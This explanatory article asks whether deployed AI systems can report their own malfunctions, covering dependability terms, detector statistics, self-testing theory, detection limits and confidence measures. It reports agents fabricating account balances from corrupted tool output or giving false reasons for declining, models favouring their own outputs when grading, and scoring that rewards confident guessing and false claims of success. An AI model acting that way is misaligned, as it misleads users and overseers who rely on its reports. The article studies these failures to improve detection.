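# Can a deployed AI system reliably report that it has malfunctioned?

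## What a malfunction is and what reporting one requires

A malfunction report is a signal that a machine, or part of it, is not working as it should, such as a warning lamp on a car's dashboard or an error code on a washing machine. Few people who rely on these signals know how the machine works, or need to. Many people expect artificial intelligence systems to report their own faults in the same way. Whether current systems can do so depends on what counts as a malfunction and on what has to happen after a fault for a user to learn of it.

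The car's lamp is a useful comparison because its abilities are narrow and documented. The US federal rule, eCFR's *§ 86.1806-17 Onboard diagnostics*, requires vehicles from model year 2017 onwards to detect malfunctions in the emission control system, store a code for each one and alert the driver. Manufacturers demonstrate part of this by implanting leaks in the fuel-vapour system of test vehicles. A hole 0.020 inches across, about half a millimetre, must light the lamp. Manufacturers must also state the conditions under which the vehicle will miss such a leak. To reduce false alarms, the computer stores a "pending" code when it first detects a problem and lights the lamp only if it detects the problem again, according to the TransportPolicy page *US: On Board Diagnostics*. The lamp also lights briefly when the driver turns the key, so the driver can notice a dead bulb. A driver can therefore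 draw definite conclusions from a dark lamp about a listed set of faults, but not about other parts of the car, such as the brake pads.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust computer systems, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people often use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. Many errors never produce a failure, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

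A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers during training until the output is good, rather than writing its rules by hand. While the model processes an input, it computes another set of numbers, called activations, which are the closest thing it has to a readable internal state. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software executes the request, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

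*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks a bank's agent for an account balance, and the lookup tool returns a record whose status reads "ok" and whose value reads "#Zx!!". The fault is whatever damaged the record, perhaps a bug in the account service. The error is the resulting state, in which the model has garbage in its input and treats it as a usable value. The failure occurs when the customer reads that the balance is $4,182.30, a figure the model made up. If the agent had replied that the account service returned an unreadable value, the customer would still have no balance but would know that something had failed.

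The chain repeats from one level to the next. For the agent, the tool's failure to return a balance is an external fault, and the agent's wrong answer becomes an external fault for any system that uses it. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply the older terminology to agents this way in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Other fields order the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the terms vary between standards, and follows one in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The usage of Avižienis and colleagues suits the question of self-reporting better because it has a word for the interval when something is already wrong inside the system but has not yet affected its output, and a warning could still prevent harm.

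A failure is signalled when the system detects a loss of service and reports it. Writers on AI commonly call a failure that the system does not report a "silent failure", but Avižienis and colleagues call it "unsignaled" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. The detection mechanism can also fail, either by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong or by missing a real loss.

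Whether a tool's failure is flagged greatly affects what an agent tells its user. Sethi and colleagues forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that always returned something unusable, and analysed 688 queries whose answer lay within the tool's declared scope. Under a prompt like one an operator might deploy, none of the responses misled the user when the tool's status field showed an error. When the status field read "ok" but the value was corrupted, 23.3% of responses either asserted a value or gave a false reason for declining. When the status field read "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% did. Each percentage rests on 86 queries to a 2025 model, and another model labelled the responses, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer systems, but the contrast between flagged and unflagged failures is very large.

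The share of tool failures that are silent is harder to establish. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of tool software. Of the 14,829 failures they found, 10,393 were explicit errors. After they excluded cases of uncertain type or duration, about 19% were outputs that looked normal, or nearly so, but were wrong or unusable. They caution that these figures count reported problems and do not measure how often tools fail in operation. Failures that nobody notices are not reported, which suggests that the true share of silent failures is larger.

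### What counts as a malfunction in a learned system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe failure as a departure from behaviour that is either explicitly specified or implicitly expected. The fuel-vapour system has an explicit specification, down to the width of the hole. Expectations for a language model are mostly implicit. No document lists the correct output for every question a person might ask, and the model learns its behaviour from examples through a process its developers cannot follow in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that tolerating faults depends on well-defined requirements, because without them there is no way to recognise that a system has entered an error state. Any component that is supposed to raise an alarm has the same problem, because it needs a standard to compare against and nobody has written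 one for much of what a chatbot produces.

Philosophers disagree about whether software can malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish dysfunction, where an artefact does not do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it may do its job but also produces unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that software cannot dysfunction, because a copy of a program does what its design makes it do, so any wrong result comes from an error in the design. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument assumes software is self-contained and fully determines the behaviour of the machine that runs it, and that neither assumption holds for modern systems. In their view, questions about what failed and why generally have no single clear answer.

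Language models complicate this dispute. When a model gives a false date for a battle, it runs the same kind of computation that yields correct dates for other battles. No part has broken, and it would be hard to identify a mistaken design decision. The false date may not count as a malfunction if the term means departure from design, but it plainly does if the term means departure from what the user needed. Floridi and colleagues themselves trace the problem to gaps between the designer's intended function and the user's purpose. The engineering definition is closer to the user's view, since a service can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification described the function badly. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". The narrower sense is of little use to someone who wants to be warned of errors, because a wrong answer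 does as much damage whether or not the system departed from its design.

The broad sense covers several situations that need different detectors. When an answer is wrong, every component may have run normally, and the only possible internal sign is a difference in the model's activations between sound and unsound answers. Ordinary software can catch a broken component, such as a tool that times out. A degraded service keeps producing answers, but they are slower or worse. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) includes version drift and performance collapse caused by cost limits among fifteen hidden failure modes. Such problems may be invisible in any single response, and finding them requires a comparison over time, which a model that handles one conversation cannot make. A task can also be left unfinished. If an agent stops after converting three of five files, anyone can detect this by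 comparing the record of its actions with the request.

### The model and the system around it

The deployed system that users call "the AI" consists of the model, the operator's written instructions, the tools, the software that passes text between them, the servers and the screen. Iannillo and colleagues argue that because an agent relies on tools, its quality is a property of the whole system. They injected faults into the tool calls of agents that combined two models from one family with three software frameworks. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The frameworks differed in how well they tolerated the faults, but the researchers consider this result only suggestive.

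The boundary matters for blame as well as for performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before assigning fault to an agent. Blaming the last component involved in a failure can lead engineers to repair a part that behaved correctly given its inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for cases in which every component meets its own requirements but their interaction causes a failure, and their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Even perfect self-inspection would not let a model report such a failure, because the model itself would be meeting its requirements.

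A deployed system may therefore be better or worse than its model at reporting a malfunction. The surrounding software can detect that a tool has timed out and display an error, whatever the model writes. Conversely, a tool may send the agent a clear error code that the agent leaves out of its closing message, in which case the system as a whole has still failed silently.

A system can report that something failed without explaining why. A dashboard lamp, for example, signals a fault, but a mechanic has to find the cause. Explanation is harder because one symptom can have many causes. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, gives the example of a "429" error, the standard code for too many requests. Either a flood of automatic retries or a software resource that the server never releases can produce this error, so someone who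 sees only the code cannot tell which repair is needed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems, accordingly builds separate taxonomies for fault types, symptoms and root causes.

An AI system can be right to withhold an answer but give a false reason for doing so. One response that Sethi and colleagues classify is the refusal "I am not able to access account balances". The agent did not have the figure, but the stated reason is false because its tool is meant for looking up balances. A customer who believes it will give up, when the sensible course was to try again later or tell the bank that its account service was broken. Saying only that the lookup failed would have been less harmful and would have served that customer well enough.

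### Four steps from fault to warning

For a self-reported malfunction to do a user any good, four things have to happen in order:

1. The fault leaves a trace somewhere in the system.
2. The trace reaches the part that writes the report.
3. That part makes the report.
4. The user notices the report and acts on it.

Reporting can fail at the first step because some faults leave no trace in what the agent receives. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for agents, sorts tool faults by how visible they are to the agent. A timeout is hard to mistake for a result, but stale data can look exactly like fresh data. If yesterday's balance arrives without a date, nothing in the response marks it as old. At the second step, the account service may log the corruption in a file that the model never receives. The trace may also be in activations that researchers can read but that have no influence on what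 the model says when asked whether anything is wrong.

Neither obstacle applies to the "#Zx!!" record. The garbage characters are in the text the model is processing when it writes its answer, so a response that states a balance of $4,182.30 has failed at the third step. The fourth step happens outside the system. A warning may have no effect if it comes in the last line of a long message, or if it is the tenth of the morning and the previous nine were mistaken.

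Each step depends on the one before it, so losses compound. If each step succeeded in 90% of the cases that reached it, about 66% of faults would lead a user to act (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Evidence about one step is also weak evidence about the next. For example, an experiment that detects a fault in a model's activations shows that the fault leaves a trace, but not whether the model would ever mention it.

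### Measuring a detector

Any warning system, whether a lamp or a sentence from a chatbot, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of real failures that set off the alarm. It corresponds to what Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a technique works given that the fault or error has occurred. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure that set off the alarm. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a lamp that is always on has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

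Most detectors compute a score for each case and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together, so researchers also use measures that describe the score itself. One is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average score of faulty cases and the average score of sound ones, in units of their common spread. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

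d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the alarm is as likely in sound cases as in faulty ones. The other measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty case a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.0.

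Neither measure accounts for how common failures are, although this matters a great deal. For an agent that fails 200 of 10,000 tasks, the table compares a strong detector and a weak one, both with a 5% false-alarm rate, against no detector.

| | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 20% | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 160 | 200 |
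| Share of alarms that are true | 27% | 8% | n/a |
| Risk of failure after silence | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2% |
| d′ (equal bell curves) | 2.9 | 0.8 | n/a |
| AUROC (equal bell curves) | 0.98 | 0.71 | n/a |

Nearly three out of four alarms from even the strong detector are false, because sound tasks outnumber failed ones by 49 to 1. When it raises no alarm, however, the risk of an unnoticed failure falls to about a tenth of what it would be without a detector. When the weak detector raises no alarm, the risk is still 1.7%, compared with 2% without a detector, so the user has very little reason to be more confident.

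The weak detector's AUROC of 0.71 would look respectable in a results table. If its operator lowered the threshold until half of all sound tasks triggered false alarms, the hit rate would rise to about 79% and the risk of failure after silence would fall below 1%, but the detector would also produce 4,900 needless warnings. If the agent were less reliable and failed 3,000 of the 10,000 tasks, 89% of the strong detector's alarms would be true, while 27% of the tasks the weak detector didn't flag would have failed.

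Systems that state their confidence in their answers can also be measured on calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. Calibration is valuable, but it does not provide a warning when a particular answer is wrong. An agent that stated 98% confidence on each of the 10,000 tasks would be perfectly calibrated, since 98% of them succeed, but its statements would not help identify the 200 failures.

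## What theory says about a system checking itself

Built-in self-tests work in cars and washing machines for two reasons. Engineers list the faults in advance, so each test checks for a definite condition, and the part that does the checking usually keeps working when the part it checks has failed. A leak in a car's fuel-vapour system, for instance, does not damage the computer that checks for leaks. A language model that reports on its own answer has neither advantage by default, because nobody has listed all the ways an answer can go wrong, and the same network produces both the answer and the assessment of it.

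### The cost of a shared fault

A checker is independent of what it checks if a fault in one does not make a failure of the other more likely. In the earlier example, faults spoil 2% of an agent's tasks and the stronger checker misses a tenth of those cases, so 0.2% of all tasks fail silently. If the fault also disables the checker in half of those cases, the checker misses that entire half, which is 1% of all tasks. It still misses a tenth of the other half, or 0.1% of all tasks, so the share of tasks that fail silently rises to 1.1%.

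If p is the fault rate, m the checker's miss rate while it is working, and c the share of faults that also disable it, then

share of tasks that fail silently = p × [c + (1 − c) × m].

With c at one half, even a checker that never missed a fault while working would leave 1% of tasks failing silently. Lowering c to 10% would help more, cutting silent failures to 0.38% of tasks with no improvement in the checker. But developers can easily overlook c in ordinary testing. If they implant faults in the task while keeping the checker working, they will measure a miss rate of 10% and expect silent failures in only 0.2% of tasks.

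When a language model reviews its own answer, the review is prone to the same faults as the answer. A corrupted record enters both, and a fact missing from the training data is missing from both. A short conventional program that tests whether an account balance is a number works independently of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with such guards, which engineers can understand and test thoroughly, so that the safety of the whole system depends as little as possible on the AI. They acknowledge that some guards need AI themselves. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise those vehicles, and if it was trained on images similar to those used to train the car's main system, both may miss the same vehicle.

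### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966; journal version 1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied machines whose parts test one another when any tester may itself be faulty. In their model, still known as PMC from their initials, a tester returns 0 if it finds the other unit sound and 1 if it finds it faulty. A sound tester is always right, but a faulty one may return either value regardless of the other unit's condition.

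Their main theorem states that a machine with at most t faulty units needs at least 2t + 1 units in total to locate all the faulty ones from one round of tests. Two units are too few for even one fault. If each tests the other and both return 1, either unit could be the faulty one. Any machine of 2t units has the same problem, because a faulty half can return results that mirror those of the sound half. Adding one more unit guarantees a sound majority. If every unit tests every other, at least t + 1 sound units return 0 for one another, and a group that large cannot consist entirely of faulty units.

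Three units in a ring are enough for one fault. Unit A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A.

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No set of results fits two rows, so the results always identify the fault. Suppose B returns 0 for C, and C returns 1 for A. If C were faulty, B's result would be wrong, so B would be faulty too, but the model allows only one fault. C must therefore be sound, and its result for A must be correct. Three 1s fit no row and would mean that at least two units are faulty.

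Preparata and colleagues note that a ring of three 0s means either that every unit is sound or that every unit is faulty, and only the assumed limit on the number of faults rules out the second possibility. This matters for any plan to have several copies of a language model check one another. If the copies have all learned the same false date, each can approve the others' answers, and the results will look the same as those of a healthy system. Using three copies instead of one therefore does little to detect a fault they all share.

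The theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary for a user who only wants to know that something is wrong. If one of two units is faulty, the sound one will return 1 for the other, which is a valid alarm even though it does not show which unit to replace. *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) studies systems in which up to t faulty units can be located within a set of at most t + 1 suspects. But a unit that tests only itself provides no assurance in this model, since a faulty unit may return 0 for itself.

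### When a faulty model can still check

The assumption that a faulty tester's verdict is worthless suits a processor with a burnt-out circuit better than it suits a language model. A model that gives a false date for one battle can still give correct dates for others and do arithmetic. Because its fault is partial, it may fail at a task yet check the result well, especially when checking is easier than doing the task. For example, a model that wrongly factorises 8,633 as 87 × 99 can find the mistake by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 8,613.

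There is some mathematical support for this reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two tasks, producing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. They turn a language model into a judge by classifying a text as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. For a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training, they prove that

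rate of errors in generation ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from correction terms" that are small in the cases of interest. A base model that produced errors 10% of the time would therefore misjudge at most about 5% of texts.

This does not establish that a model can catch its own errors, because the test set in the proof is half valid texts and half errors drawn uniformly at random, and a model's own errors are far from random. If the model assigns a falsehood a high probability, that probability makes the model likely to produce the falsehood and also makes the judge in the proof classify it as valid. A model that answers a direct question about its work may do better than this simple judge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

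Whether a check helps depends largely on whether it can use information that the original attempt did not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Rereading an answer could not have supplied the correct date, but a program comparing the attempts would have found that they disagreed. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. This question contained everything needed for a check, and spelling the word out letter by letter would have exposed the error.

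Experiments on models that review their own work suggest that the same faults often affect both the work and the review. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites findings that models used as evaluators favour their own outputs, and that this bias does harm when those outputs are wrong. It also cites a 2024 study in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. The models in that study are now old, so its result may not hold for current ones. Still, developers cannot assume that a faulty model can check itself well, and need to measure this for each task.

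### Limits on detecting strange inputs

A system might also warn of a likely failure by detecting that an input is unlike its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from normal inputs, because nobody can collect examples of every surprise in advance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when such detection is learnable. It is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough normal examples, comes as close as desired to the best achievable error rate in every situation under consideration.

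There is a proof that no algorithm can learn to tell normal inputs from abnormal ones if the situations it must handle include all possible combinations of the two. The difficulty arises with inputs that could be either, such as a bank balance that may be stale. The best verdict on an ambiguous input depends on how often abnormal inputs of that sort occur, and the training data contain no information about that.

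Fang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, detection is unlearnable even when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap. The conditions are that the detector comes from a family of classifiers with limited capacity, such as neural networks of a fixed design generally have, and that this family can flag any given input and accept an unlimited number of inputs as normal. They obtain similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty is not just where to set the alarm threshold.

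Detection is possible under narrower assumptions. If the system faces only finitely many normal distributions and its inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if one classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the normal inputs and on every kind of abnormal input that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

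Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that detection can be learned in more cases if the number of training examples may depend on the situation. Even then, it is not enough that normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap. But if a gap of at least a known width separates them, a detector can accept an input as normal only if it lies closer than that width to an example already seen. This detector never accepts an abnormal input, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input do not overlap and either kind follows a sufficiently smooth distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work reasonably well because real data often have such properties.

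The garbled record "#Zx!!" is probably far from any ordinary balance, so a detector of this kind has a fair chance of catching it, but it can't catch the stale balance without a date. A model may also answer an unusual question correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so even a perfect detector of strange inputs would miss some failures and raise some false alarms.

### Limits on detecting false statements

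Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study the detection of hallucinations, the usual term for plausible falsehoods that a model produces. Their detector is given a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, but is not told which world is the actual one. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it is always right about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

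They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could also work out from the true statements alone which world it is in. A 1980 result by the computer scientist Dana Angluin shows that few collections of worlds allow this. For example, suppose a model can produce infinitely many statements, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. However long the detector waits, it will have seen only finitely many true statements, so it cannot tell whether one of the remaining statements is false or all of them are true and have yet to appear.

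Labelled errors remove this obstacle. If the detector receives every possible statement with a label of true or false, it can wait for a statement labelled false that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds, and they take it as support for training detectors on errors that experts have marked.

Both results are further from practice than they may appear. The positive one sets no limit on how long the detector may need, and it assumes error-free labels. The framework also ignores prompts and treats every statement as clearly true or false. Most importantly, the detector only has to decide whether a model ever hallucinates. Current models are already known to hallucinate, and a user needs to know whether the answer on the screen is false. Xu and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026),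 also proved that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Their proof does not establish how often errors will occur or whether a model could flag them.

These theorems show that no detector can work in every situation if it learns only from correct examples. They don't rule out a useful warning. A detector for one product can also use labelled errors, the model's activations and outside records, and it can be worth having even if it misses some failures.

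### Why a model may guess instead of admitting ignorance

Even a model with good information about its own errors may give no warning if its training favoured guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, encourage guessing. A typical benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

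Suppose that two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and would guess right on a fifth of the rest. A model that answers "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70 and states no falsehoods, while one that guesses ranks higher with a score of 76, despite stating 24 falsehoods. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's score would fall to 52. More generally, if the test deducts w points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75%.

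Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the main benchmarks award points. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests is not enough while those benchmarks still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* extends the argument to training in which a separate program, the reward model, scores the answers. Reward models learn from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. The paper adds that using another language model as the grader makes the problem worse.

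The argument also applies to an agent's report on a task if the grader sometimes accepts false claims of success. If the grader always recognises a failed task and gives it zero, a false claim scores no higher than an honest report, so training favours neither. If the grader accepts one false claim in ten, a false claim has an expected score of 0.1, while an honest report of failure still scores zero. Rewarding models for admitting failure would change this, and researchers have begun to train models this way.

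Unlike the impossibility theorems, this argument identifies a cause that developers can change. Its main weakness is that it shows which way the incentive pushes but not how strongly, so it cannot show how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from scoring and how much from a lack of information about its own errors. Better scoring would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

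### Whether a self-assessment should overrule an answer

Agolli distinguishes three ways a system can relate to information about its own errors. The system contains the information if someone examining its internal states could recover it. It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions the system reaches or keeps when someone challenges them. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects what the system concludes about whether its answers are justified. A classifier that detects errors from a model's activations shows only that the model contains the information, which is the first of the four steps from fault to warning.

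Agolli then challenges what he calls the veto, a common rule for self-correcting agents under which the agent withdraws any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. He argues that even if the self-assessment is usually right, the veto can do harm when the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses information that the self-assessment lacks. An agent that keeps a conclusion while judging it unjustified is "epistemically akratic", and he argues that such an agent may be working better than one without the conflict.

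His example has 1,000 cases in which an agent reaches a conclusion and then receives a warning that its reasoning was defective. The warning is right in 900 of them. An internal signal, which is not available to the self-assessment, is present in 95% of the cases where the reasoning was sound and 5% of the cases where it was defective. The agent keeps its conclusion when the signal is present.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
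|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps, it scores 50 without the veto and 37 with it. Overall reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether the self-assessment should override the agent when they disagree.

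The arithmetic is correct, but the example is less damaging to the veto than it first appears. A self-assessment that rejected everything would be right in 900 cases, so being right in 920 is a modest achievement. The result also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the disputed cases, the veto gives up 57 sound conclusions to avoid 44 unsound ones. It is the better policy if keeping an unsound conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a sound one does good, and for a false bank balance or a wrong medical dose the ratio is surely higher. The signal must also be very accurate. If it were present in 80% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones, keeping conclusions only when the signal was present would score −10, which is worse than giving up every conclusion.

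Agolli acknowledges that the result depends on the weights, but his proposal to treat a negative self-assessment as a reason to investigate applies more widely. Suppose that reporting a conclusion has the same gains and losses as keeping it, and that a check subtracts 0.2 points and catches every unsound report. When the self-assessment disputes a conclusion, reporting it without a check scores about 0.13 points on average, and reporting it after a check scores about 0.36. When the self-assessment approves a conclusion, a check lowers the average from about 0.95 to 0.77. The self-assessment is therefore useful for deciding what to check, even though it should not determine what to withdraw. A user who sees "this result may be wrong" next to an answer can likewise treat it as a reason to check.

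He also warns against training agents until their conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agreement can come from better reasoning, but it can also come from training a self-assessment that approves every conclusion and so gives no information. In that case, the training would have destroyed the checker's independence, while the fall in the number of conflicts would look like progress.

It is unclear whether any real system resembles the example. Agolli cites a 2025 experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B, in which the model's internal confidence in an answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. This suggests that some information about likely errors affects which answers a model keeps. He also cites a 2026 study in which models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions to abstain. But these experiments concern whether answers are correct, while his argument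 requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and the two can differ. He says no study has shown that such a signal guides a model after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. To test this, he proposes altering the signal to see whether the model's conclusions change while its self-assessment stays the same, and then altering the evaluator's record to look for the opposite pattern.

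### Reliability without understanding

A person who relies on a system without understanding it may appeal to its record. The philosopher Alex John London defended such reliance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although how it works remains uncertain. In London's view, careful evidence that a treatment or diagnostic system works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if it is reliable, and that validation, robustness tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge can provide evidence of reliability.

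Critics object that a good record may not be enough. Andrew Smart and colleagues argued in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that decisions with moral consequences need a further justification, which has to come from human procedures around the machine. A record is also hard to apply to a single case, because every case belongs to many classes. A system may be right in 98% of all cases but in only 70% of those involving rare diseases, and the 98% figure is of little use to a patient with a rare disease. Without some understanding of the system, it is hard to know which class matters.

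Bloomfield and Rushby object on more quantitative grounds that testing alone can justify confidence only for everyday risks, because critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion uses. By a standard statistical rule, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of one failure in a million uses therefore needs about three million flawless trials under realistic conditions, and a claim of one in a billion needs about three billion. Engineers of conventional systems supplement testing with a nearly complete understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for current AI. Their argument does little to weaken London's position where an error rate of a few per cent is acceptable and trials can measure it.

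A fault signal strengthens the case for relying on a system without requiring anyone to understand it better. With the strong detector described earlier, the user no longer has to apply one average success rate to every task and can save further checks for tasks that raise an alarm. The signal's record needs the same scrutiny as the system's. Developers have to compare the signal with outcomes established by other means, because relying on the system's own assurance that its warnings are accurate would be circular. The comparison must also include faults that affect the answer and the warning together.

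Lithium is again a useful comparison. The effective dose is close to a toxic one, so doctors regularly measure the concentration of lithium in the patient's blood. They can act on the measurement without knowing how lithium affects mood, because the laboratory's equipment does not depend on the drug and its accuracy has been tested on samples of known concentration.

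## Experiments on whether a model knows its answer is wrong

Researchers test whether a language model has information about its own mistakes by asking it questions with known answers, recording some signal of its doubt, and measuring how well that signal separates wrong answers from right ones. Most of these experiments use trivia, mathematics or multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark. Some signals come from inside the model and others from what it writes, so comparing them can show whether internal information about an error also appears in the model's report.

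### Ways to measure doubt

The simplest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model for an answer and then for the probability that the answer is correct. But the stated percentage is also generated text, and it may not depend on whatever inside the model distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

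In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with an answer the model had proposed, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True), because this is a finer measure than the reply itself.

Token probabilities can indicate a model's uncertainty without a second question. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A low probability for an important token suggests uncertainty, but this may be about wording rather than fact, as when the probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Some companies do not reveal these probabilities. A developer can then compute probabilities with a different model, but *Hallucination Detection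 and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these measure the other model's uncertainty.

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Software then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The count-based version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, uses the share p of answers in each group:

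semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year London's Tower Bridge opened. Five answers mean 1894, which is correct, three mean 1886, when construction began, and two mean 1890. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. Dividing by ln 10, the highest possible value for ten answers, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

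| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | On a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All mean 1894 (right) | 0 | 0 |
| Five 1894, three 1886, two 1890 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 | 1 |
| All mean 1886 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |

The method cannot distinguish the last row of the table from the first. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. It can also flag correct answers. One model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the software flagged the correct answer because it had put the two versions in separate groups.

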